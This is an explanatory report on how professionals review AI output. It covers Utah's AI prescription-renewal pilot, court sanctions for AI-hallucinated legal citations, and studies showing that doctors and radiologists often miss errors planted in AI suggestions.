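The early safety record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about an AI working alone. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident after about three months, and the company rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to misuse the system might exploit, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctors authorized every prescription, so their review may have prevented some of the harm that the later phases would expose. Those doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

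Doctors judged that 31% of the cases the AI passed to them didn't need a doctor. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state's office welcomed the caution and wrote that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it, as quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If Doctronic loosens the system, the 91% agreement rate will describe a version no longer in use. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, warns of such "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

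### Who answers for a bad renewal

Utah's licensing division has agreed not to act against Doctronic for these renewals while the company follows the contract. It has also agreed not to discipline the company's clinicians for relying on the AI if they were only named as the prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

This reverses the usual rule that the licence holder is responsible for the work. It would be unfair to discipline doctors for renewals they had no chance to see, but the promise could also put doctors who review renewals at greater risk of discipline than those who don't. A doctor who reviews a renewal does more than lend a name to it, and so may fall outside the protection.

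Patients can still sue Doctronic because the contract leaves their legal remedies intact. However, the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarizes Mello's analysis. The state's presentation to the medical board mentions updated terms "to clarify liability". Mello thinks the trial deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", as quoted in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

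The state's strongest power is to end the agreement at any time and for any reason. That could protect patients better than disciplining one doctor, since it would stop every automated renewal at once. But someone has to notice a problem first, and Doctronic is required to report only the harm it becomes aware of.

Utah is already expanding the approach. According to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), its trials now include Legion, Nolla and August AI as well as Doctronic, and two large health systems have joined. The state has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals. One long-term idea is to license an AI somewhat as the state licenses a physician, with a state-monitored "digital residency". The regulator could suspend such a licence, but an injured patient would still need a company or an insurer to pay compensation.

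### An AI law firm in England

In May 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorized Garfield, an AI-based law firm whose software helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Professionals remained responsible under this arrangement. The authority could approve the business itself because it regulates law firms as well as individual solicitors.

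The software takes a step only after the client approves it. It may not propose case law, because the authority saw a high risk of hallucination there. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as other firms. At the launch, co-founder Philip Young, a solicitor, was checking every output and planned to check only a sample later. The authority's announcement included no error rates and no criteria for when to make that change.

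A client's approval is useful but can't replace a solicitor's. A builder who is owed £800 will notice if a letter has the wrong amount or date, but is unlikely to notice if a claim form omits something the court requires. Once Young checks only a sample, the client may be the only person who reads the form before it goes out. Still, small debt claims are a fairly good place to try this, since the documents are standard and the sums are limited.

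### Illinois and the federation

An Illinois law in force since August 2025 bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients. AI may draft treatment plans only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. Therapists can still use it for scheduling, billing and notes. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 for each breach.

A ban on AI conversations makes more sense in therapy than for prescription renewals, because in therapy the conversation is the treatment. A doctor who spots a bad renewal within an hour can often call the pharmacy before the patient collects the drug, but a therapist who reads the transcript the next day can't take back a harmful reply to someone in crisis. But under the Illinois law, some people who can't find or afford a therapist will go without therapy, and the state won't learn from a supervised trial whether AI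 could have helped them safely.

Other states may soon have shared guidelines to draw on. In 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards set up a workgroup to write recommendations or model guidelines on AI in medical practice, especially tools that work "with limited or no direct physician supervision". The group will study trials such as Utah's, services that sell AI care directly to patients, and AI built into hospital records. It will also consider which standard of care should apply to an AI tool. The federation announced no date for the report.

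### Approval beforehand or audit afterwards

The different arrangements look like this side by side.

| | What humans review | When full review ends | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' agents in California | Filings and legal advice, beforehand | Never | The lawyer |
| Doctronic in Utah | Every renewal, then 5–10% | By contract, after 1,250 patients, if the state agrees | The company, to patients and the state |
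| Garfield in England | Every output, then a sample | At a date not announced at launch | Named solicitors and the firm |
| Treatment plans in Illinois | Every AI-drafted plan, beforehand | Never | The therapist |

Utah's early results show how reducing review could affect patients. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor would find appropriate on the information available. In phase one, doctors can stop all 22. In phase two, they see all 22 after the prescriptions have gone out, which may be soon enough if they review them the same day. In phase three, a 10% sample would include about two. The other 20 patients could take the drug for up to 90 days unless a pharmacist objected. Most would probably not be harmed, since the disagreements so far have been mild.

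An audit mainly shows how often the AI is wrong, and only if it covers enough cases. As with a lawyer's sample of contract summaries, a clean result can mislead, because a check of 72 renewals would find none of these errors about 11% of the time. Over several months, though, auditors could spot a pattern that a doctor approving one renewal at a time would miss, such as the AI repeatedly overlooking kidney tests for the same drug.

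Sampling saves time. If a review takes two minutes, doctors would spend 24 hours approving 720 renewals, but less than two and a half hours checking a tenth of them. Reviewing every renewal indefinitely would remove much of the benefit that Utah hopes for, especially in rural counties with few doctors.

Utah could have doctors keep approving renewals of blood thinners and flecainide in advance but audit only a sample of renewals for allergy tablets. The state could also set an error rate at which full review would resume, since the contract doesn't include one. Both changes would make phase three considerably safer and take a modest amount of doctors' time.

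Lawyers have less reason to stop approving court filings in advance. Even a busy litigator files only a few documents a day and can read each one before an agent sends it.

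## What happens to professionals who do not check?

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting citations that an AI had invented. American courts have since penalized well over a hundred other lawyers. The typical penalty is still a few thousand dollars, but some lawyers have been suspended for months, usually after misleading a judge about what they had done. Doctors and nurses seem to have faced almost no discipline for failing to check an AI's work.

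### The first famous case

The lawyers in *Mata* were opposing an airline's request to dismiss a passenger's injury claim. They had trouble finding federal decisions through their limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

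Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "acts of conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court. Besides paying the fine, they had to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin's entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Castel punished them both for the original error and for failing to correct the record promptly.

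The software developer Willison (2025) recalled hoping in 2023 that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against similar mistakes, and he called that hope naive.

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party relied on material an AI had hallucinated. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Some entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punishments. The total also excludes hallucinated material that nobody noticed.

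*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. After years of growth, the quarterly number has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter, still incomplete, had 117.

The latest figure makes the decline look steeper than it is. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, but Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November. If the quarters follow the dates of the decisions, at least 33 of those must be from before October. The third-quarter figure will probably rise too. Decisions also come months after the filings they concern, so the numbers are a poor measure of what lawyers filed this autumn.

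Cases of false AI citations show no clear decline in Britain. A barrister's tracker listed 76 suspected and confirmed cases on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Most of the people in Charlotin's database represented themselves. Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers. The vendor Vaquill AI counted the American entries on 12 October and found lawyers in 587 of 1,492, or 39%.

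| American cases involving lawyers | Number |
|---|---|
| Decided in 2023 | 4 |
| Decided in 2024 | 14 |
| Decided in 2025 | 207 |
| Decided in 2026, to 12 October | 361 |
| Marked as including a professional sanction | 116 |
| With a sum of money recorded | 158 |
| Median sum | $3,000 |

Only about one case in five led to a professional sanction. The largest monetary sanction was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers deleted the fake cases from their brief but kept the statements of law they had cited those cases to support, which the court called a coverup.

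### Five different outcomes

The simplest outcome is a fine. *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the case behind California's new citation rule, ended in a $10,000 fine and a referral to the State Bar (Ham, 2026, *When AI gets lawyers in trouble*). Referrals are fairly common. Ham gives a January 2026 tally of 312 cases involving lawyers and 70 referrals to regulators.

In *Ayinde*, decided in June 2025, England's High Court warned that lawyers who cite fake authorities risk contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. Deliberately putting false material before a court can amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The judges were considering two sets of filings. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, because a solicitor had relied on the client's own research. The judges did not start contempt proceedings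 or refer anyone to the police, but referred the lawyers to their regulators.

The problem continued after the warning. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a November Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent, apparently taken from an AI answer in a web search. According to the Guardian, two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory".

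California's regulators have started to act against lawyers' licences. In April 2026 the State Bar Court approved a one-year suspension for Sepideh Ardestani, of which she had to serve 30 days. She had filed a motion that cited nonexistent cases and misquoted others, and a federal court had already fined her $1,500. She denied that AI was responsible and called the errors typographical. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that the State Bar Court counted her lack of candour against her and her 14 years without discipline in her favour. Prosecutors charged two more lawyers that spring. In February another lawyer had accepted discipline over invented quotations in appeal briefs, after the court found gross negligence (Konnath, 2026, *Calif. Atty Agrees To Discipline From State Bar Over AI Errors*).

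In July a State Bar judge refused to send a lawyer accused of citing AI-invented cases to the alternative discipline programme, which is meant for lawyers with addiction or mental health problems. The judge doubted there could be any grounds for it, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*. That seems right, since failing to read a case before citing it is neither an addiction nor a mental health problem. But these cases are still a small part of the regulators' work. None of the five lawyers in Daily Journal's *Discipline Report* (2026) for September was disciplined over AI.

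A firm's AI policy may protect the firm but not the lawyer. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, decided on 13 November 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered a lawyer who chaired his or her firm's AI subcommittee to pay $2,500 personally. The court spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), after learning that quotations in the brief did not exist, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

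In 114 American cases analysed by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, most of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms.

Courts can sanction supervisors for other people's errors. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a lawyer at the large firm Butler Snow added ChatGPT's citations to a colleague's draft without checking them. The federal judge in Alabama reprimanded both lawyers and the head of their practice group, whose name was on the filings but who had not reviewed the citations. She removed all three from the case and referred them to the state bar but, as in Delaware, did not sanction the firm. Lawyers also cannot excuse a filing they signed by blaming an employee, a contractor or an AI tool, according to a June 2026 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, as reported by Hoodline (2026).

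### Lying costs more than the mistake

In that ruling, the court fined two Orange County immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months (Toohey, *Orange County immigration attorneys suspended for filing briefs filled with AI-hallucinated errors*). For two years, their firm's filings must include a sworn statement about AI use.

One suspension can lead to another. The Board of Immigration Appeals then barred one of the two lawyers from the immigration courts for six months, and on 1 October it made its decision a precedent (Mullane, 2026, *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*). A ban like this could take away most of an immigration lawyer's work.

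The heaviest recent penalty came on 24 November 2026, when Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases. When a federal judge asked for copies, the lawyer sent 1,395 pages of other decisions, and she admitted using AI only when questioned at a hearing. The case against her also involved more than $647,000 she owed in judgments, most of it for malpractice over a roofing dispute, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

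The table lists these with other penalties since June. The Ontario case comes from Mach (2026), *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied*, and the British case from Dino (2026), *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*. The Florida case comes from Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*, the Massachusetts case from Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, and the New Mexico case from Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026).

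| 2026 | Where | Penalty | Besides the unchecked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Ninth Circuit | Six-month suspension, $2,500 each | False statements about AI use |
| July | Ontario | Temporary suspension | Lied about using ChatGPT |
| August | Florida | Fine, referral to the bar | At least 46 hallucinations, no apology |
| September | Massachusetts | Removal from the case, up to $10,000 in costs | Errors in three filings |
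| September | United Kingdom | Ban by a tribunal | Repeated failure to verify |
| September | New Mexico | Contempt, $5,000, referral | Invented witnesses in a murder appeal; client not told |
| November | Delaware | $2,500 | "Correction" that left the false account in place |
| November | Ohio | Indefinite suspension | Evasion in court, unpaid judgments, neglected clients |

Nearly every lawyer in the table did something worse than fail to check once. The Ninth Circuit wrote that an apology and early disclosure might have earned the immigration lawyers a lighter penalty, and the Fifth Circuit said much the same in February when it fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. California's Supreme Court has suggested appointing a referee to investigate whether a district attorney relied on AI. Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message* concludes that a lawyer's response matters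 as much as the error.

Treating lawyers who quickly admit their mistakes more leniently is sensible, because they save the court work. But it also means that lawyers who fail to check face only a light penalty if they then confess. No American lawyer seems to have permanently lost a licence for unchecked AI output alone.

### Doctors and nurses

As of early December 2026, no medical or nursing board seems to have published a decision disciplining a clinician specifically for failing to check an AI's output. Nobody seems to keep a list like Charlotin's for medicine either.

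Clinicians do not necessarily check more carefully than lawyers. An audit in Ontario, reported in May 2026, found that AI note-taking tools intended for the province's doctors had produced incorrect or incomplete information. Some discipline may also be hard to identify, because a board that punishes a doctor for keeping inaccurate records may not mention in its order that software wrote them. Many complaints end in private, and the public ones take time. The Ohio lawyer filed her brief in the spring of 2025 and lost her licence about a year and a half later, even though the court had established the facts within months. A medical case might take even longer, because the board would first have to find out that there was an error.

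### Do lawyers get punished because they are easy to catch?

Lawyers face penalties and clinicians mostly don't. The main reason is probably that an opponent can look up a citation in minutes, whereas a false line in a medical note may never be discovered.

In several court cases, the opposing side found the fabrications. In Ohio, the city of Cleveland reported invented cases in a brief about two weeks after receiving it. In December 2025, opposing lawyers exposed fabricated quotations in a Los Angeles appeal, and the court imposed a $7,500 sanction (Bloomberg Government's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025)). Opponents can now also ask to be paid for the work of finding fabrications. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their fake cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating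 Overworked Judges*.

Opponents sometimes miss fabrications, though. In *Noland*, the court found the fabrications itself and refused to award the opponents their costs because they had missed them. So a lawyer's brief has at least two readers who might check it, and one of them, the court, can impose a penalty immediately.

The kinds of error that courts punish also fit this pattern. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reports that fabricated citations are the most common type in Charlotin's database, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. This evidence is limited because Charlotin collects only hallucinations, so he would leave out a poorly argued brief with genuine citations, however much its author used AI.

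Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that conceded points their client could have contested, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A free tool can reveal a fake citation, but only a lawyer who knows the case would notice a needless concession. The opponent may well notice it too but has good reason to keep quiet, so a client who loses may never learn why.

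In scientific publishing, errors can spread even when they are easy to check. A reference in a medical journal is about as easy to check as a legal citation, but Fortune (2026) reported that one biomedical paper in 277 contained at least one nonexistent reference in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Unlike a litigant facing a brief with false citations, a journal's readers lose nothing by not checking the references. Service workers likewise neglected to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors, according to a March 2026 paper described in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026).

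Even an easily detected error is therefore caught only if somebody has a reason to look for it. Patients have a reason to check the medical note but rarely see it while they remember the conversation well, and the next doctor usually relies on it.

### Have the penalties reduced the errors?

There is little sign that penalties deterred lawyers before 2026. American cases involving lawyers who had not checked AI output rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, even as judges imposed fines and newspapers reported them. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training courses and judges' appeals. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* had already reasoned that fines and embarrassment could not be working when there were so many cases to cite.

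Charlotin attributes the decline in 2026 largely to better AI models and tools, so it may not be a sign of deterrence. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 invented more citations than an older model, which suggests that progress has not been steady. But the study tested models without access to legal databases, which many lawyers' tools now have.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves is a rough way to separate the two explanations, because better tools help both groups but only lawyers can lose a licence. If the threat of discipline were working, the lawyers' share of cases should fall. It was 39% in both the January tally (312 of 806) and Vaquill AI's American count in October. These figures show no sign that penalties have an effect, but they don't prove that penalties have none, because the two counts may cover different countries and lawyers may have taken up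 AI faster than other litigants.

Some lawyers cite fake cases again even after a court has caught them. An Alabama lawyer promised not to do it again and then did, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. In June 2026 Masnick, who writes about technology law, described a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. These lawyers had already been caught, so ignorance of the risk can't explain their later errors.

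Small fines may be part of the reason some lawyers still don't check. If a lawyer thinks that failing to catch a fake citation has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a $3,000 fine, the expected cost is $300, which many lawyers charge for an hour's work. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Bloomberg that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. A fine that large would be hard on a small practice, and it might encourage other lawyers to hide their mistakes.

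Courts would probably deter more lawyers from filing invented citations if they caught more of them. The non-profit Free Law Project offers software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. If courts ran it on each filing, a lawyer could expect an invented citation to be found within the day. The software would not detect when a brief cites a real case but misstates its contents.

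## Do professionals catch AI errors when they review?

Professionals often miss AI errors when they review. In one simulation, doctors missed two thirds of the errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, and in several others, wrong AI advice led doctors to give wrong answers. Bar associations and medical boards rely on human reviewers to catch AI mistakes, so these results are relevant to nearly every duty they have written. Reviewers seem to do better when they know the subject well and can compare the output with a source. On some diagnostic tests, though, AI now scores so far above individual doctors that a reviewer could do harm by rejecting correct answers.

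### Errors in messages to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor received 18 messages like those patients send through an online portal, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit as they saw fit and "send". Four of the 18 drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission, and the researchers checked whether each doctor corrected it.

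Twenty doctors each reviewed four faulty AI-drafted replies to patients and missed 66.6% of them on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians. About 53 of the 80 faulty replies would have reached patients. At least 13 doctors missed the error in each draft, so a single unusually hard message can't explain the result. Only one doctor fixed all four, and that may have been luck. If every doctor had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, about one in five groups of 20 would include someone who caught them all.

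Eighteen of the 20 doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 15 agreed that they were safe to use. At least 14 doctors called the drafts safe after missing an error in them. In California, a clinic could send all 53 faulty replies without mentioning AI, because a doctor had reviewed them.

The study was small and involved no real patients, so the miss rate in practice could be lower or higher. A doctor who has treated someone for years might notice a wrong drug at once, but a doctor clearing a full inbox at the end of the day probably reads less carefully than a volunteer in a study.

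### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, recounts that autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because people grew complacent.

Even careful professionals can accept an AI's error, because following a tool that is usually right is sensible and saves effort. Seeing an answer also makes people less likely to look for evidence against it. A doctor writing a reply from scratch has to open the latest blood test to know what to say, but can approve a fluent draft without looking at the test.

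Training in AI does not eliminate the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

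Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, but both groups received the same advice on three of them. If the whole difference came from the other three, diagnostic reasoning scores on those cases were about 28 points lower with the faulty advice, and the share of cases in which the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right was about 37 points lower.

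Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, which may have reduced the damage. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did make that comparison. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were unaided.

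Experience in the field gives some protection against AI errors. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the study's results.

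| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still misread over half of the mammograms.

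The radiologists began with ten correct suggestions, which resemble the "past experience" that may let a lawyer check a tool less under the American Bar Association's opinion. Those suggestions gave them no warning of the 12 errors that followed.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a more recent experiment, which used text descriptions of breast scans with risk estimates from a language model. The more advanced of two groups of trainee radiologists had about 91% lower odds of showing automation bias than the other group. The experiment included only 20 trainees, so the true effect may well be smaller.

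Knowing the field may therefore help a reviewer catch AI errors more than knowing about AI does. Regulators ask lawyers and doctors to understand how their AI tools work, which helps them decide when to use one. But a doctor who understands language models well and has never seen a case of lupus would still struggle to notice that the AI missed one.

People also defer to a machine more when its output is hard to check, and showing them the machine's reasons does not reliably help. According to *Cognitive reshaping*, explanations sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Alberta's nursing college wants nurses to use only tools that explain their output, but a plausible explanation of a wrong answer may give the nurse another reason to believe it.

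In an older study of electrocardiograms, or heart tracings, clinicians could check the software's diagnosis against the tracing itself. *Black Box Warning* reports that they still accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases, and that 10% led to unnecessary drugs. That miss rate is much lower than the one for Biro's messages. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the result fits the idea that reviewers catch more errors when they can easily check the source.

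### Law students and their finished work

Three randomized trials in law enrolled students, and the researchers graded the finished work instead of counting how many AI errors the students caught. The earliest, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

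Newer tools did better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; first released in March 2025) compared students assigned to work with Vincent AI, a legal research product, with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, or without AI. The 127 participants came from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and they raised productivity by 50% to 130% in five of six tasks.

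Vincent AI also did not lead to more hallucinations in the students' work, but this is weak evidence about how well the students reviewed its output. The number of hallucinations in a finished memo depends on how many the tool produced and how many the student removed. If the tool produced none, a student who checked nothing would still hand in a memo without any.

The most relevant trial for reviewers is a recent one, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, in which about 100 Minnesota law students wrote a memo in stages. Only some had AI for the early work. Those students did 50% to 70% better at combining the source materials, and they also did better on a later analysis that everyone completed without AI. Using AI early did not seem to weaken their reasoning, at least over one exercise.

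In the last stage, all the students revised their memos with AI. This often improved weak drafts but sometimes made strong ones worse, apparently because students accepted the AI's changes in place of their own better analysis. A good lawyer who asks an AI to polish a brief is in much the same position and has to decide which changes to keep.

Luck in grading could explain part of this pattern. If some of the best first drafts got lucky grades, their revisions would score lower on average even if their quality hadn't changed. All the students revised with AI, so there was no comparison group to show how large this effect was. The tasks were also more structured than most legal work. The result is still a useful warning for lawyers, who usually think of review as removing AI errors, because these students may have let AI add errors during revision.

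### Unused drafts and edited drafts

Outside experiments, clinicians seem less willing to accept what AI writes for them. From October 2023 to August 2024, 75 health professionals in a large New York City health system used 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted for them, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). But the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so an unused draft is not necessarily one that a clinician read and judged to be wrong.

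Clinicians also edit most of the drafts they use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that in real clinics nearly all drafts needed changes before they could be sent. Researchers commonly measure these changes by "edit distance", the amount of text that differs between the draft and the final message.

Edit distance, which measures how much of a draft's text was changed, is a poor measure of whether review works. The AI's drafts tend to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so a doctor might cut three polite sentences, which would count as a heavy edit, and leave a wrong dose in the fourth. Another doctor might correct a wrong dose by changing one digit, which would count as a very small edit.

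Judging an ambient scribe by how much clinicians change its notes would have the same problem. In the earlier example of the cough, a doctor who rewrites the treatment plan but leaves in the invented chest pain has edited a lot and still missed the error. To find out whether the review worked, someone would have to compare the signed note with a recording of the visit.

### Rare errors

The number of errors that get past a reviewer depends on how many the AI makes and what share of them the reviewer misses:

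errors that get through = AI's error rate × share missed

If 5% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, 2% of outputs go out wrong (5% × 0.4). If a better tool gets only 1% wrong, but the reviewer catches only 20% of the errors because they now rarely see one, 0.8% go out wrong (1% × 0.8). The table adds a tool in between. The catch rates are invented for illustration.

| AI's error rate | Share caught | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Errors that get through per 1,000 |
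|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 3% | 30% | 9 | 21 |
| 1% | 20% | 2 | 8 |

A better tool can make the final result slightly worse, as in the second row, if reviewers relax faster than the tool improves. But once the tool makes fewer than 20 errors per 1,000, the client or patient is better off than with the first tool, even if nobody checks the output.

As the tools make fewer errors, reviewers catch fewer for the same amount of reading. A person reads about 33 outputs for each error they catch with the first tool, and 500 with the last. After reading 499 correct outputs in a row, a professional will find it hard to be suspicious of the next one.

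Reviewers probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. People who expect to find nothing stop looking sooner, as psychologists have seen in people who search images for rare targets. Reviewers also get less practice at recognizing errors. And as tools improve, the crude mistakes probably disappear first, leaving errors that are harder to see.

Errors were common in all the experiments with doctors. They affected four of Biro's 18 drafts (22%), half of the cases for Qazi's treatment group, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions to Dratsch's radiologists (30%). Some tools are that unreliable, including the ones lawyers buy for fifty-state surveys. If a tool were wrong only 1% of the time, reviewers would probably miss an even larger share of its errors than they did in these studies.

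Planting many errors lets researchers run smaller experiments. Biro's 20 doctors edited a total of 360 drafts, 80 of which were faulty. At an error rate of 1%, the team would have needed 8,000 drafts, or 400 per doctor, to observe 80 faulty ones. None of these experiments followed reviewers through weeks of ordinary work with an occasional mistake in it, which is the situation the professional rules are meant for. The participants also did not risk losing a licence. That threat might make reviewers more careful, although American lawyers kept citing invented cases in court filings long after judges began fining people for it.

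Utah's prescription trial is closer to ordinary work. Doctors there agreed with nearly all of the renewals the AI recommended, which suggests that errors are rare. But because the doctors were reviewing recommendations the AI had already made, some of their agreement may be due to automation bias. The state could test this by adding a few deliberately unsuitable renewals to phase one and cancelling any that the doctors approved.

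Nurses may face the opposite problem, because correct alerts can be rare. If nine in ten sepsis warnings on a ward are false alarms, a nurse will soon learn to expect false alarms and may dismiss the real one. Her record up to then would look excellent, because all her earlier dismissals were correct.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

So far, the reviewer could at least have recognized the right answer. That is no longer a safe assumption in diagnosis.

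On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step simulations. An earlier version of the paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains that a language model holds the case file and releases information only when the doctor or the AI asks for it.

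MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Suppose one of those physicians, using references, reviewed the AI's diagnoses in 100 of the hard cases. If the physician and the AI made mistakes independently, the cases would divide as follows.

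| | Physician's own diagnosis right | Physician's own diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 30 | 53 |
| AI wrong | 6 | 11 |

Only the AI is right in 53 cases, and only the physician is right in six. A physician who overrode the AI at every disagreement would lose 53 correct diagnoses to gain six, while one who approved everything without reading it would get 83 right. To do better than that, the physician has to correct more of the AI's errors in those six cases than they introduce elsewhere. If the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for doctors, there are fewer than six errors the physician can correct.

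Real reviewers would do better than this crude model suggests, because they can change their minds. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), a report on a study by researchers at Harvard and a Boston hospital, gives an example. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs improves, then gets worse, and the medical team suspects that the medication isn't working. The AI finds a history of lupus in the records and correctly suggests heart inflammation. A doctor who hadn't thought of lupus could still look at the record and see that the suggestion made sense.

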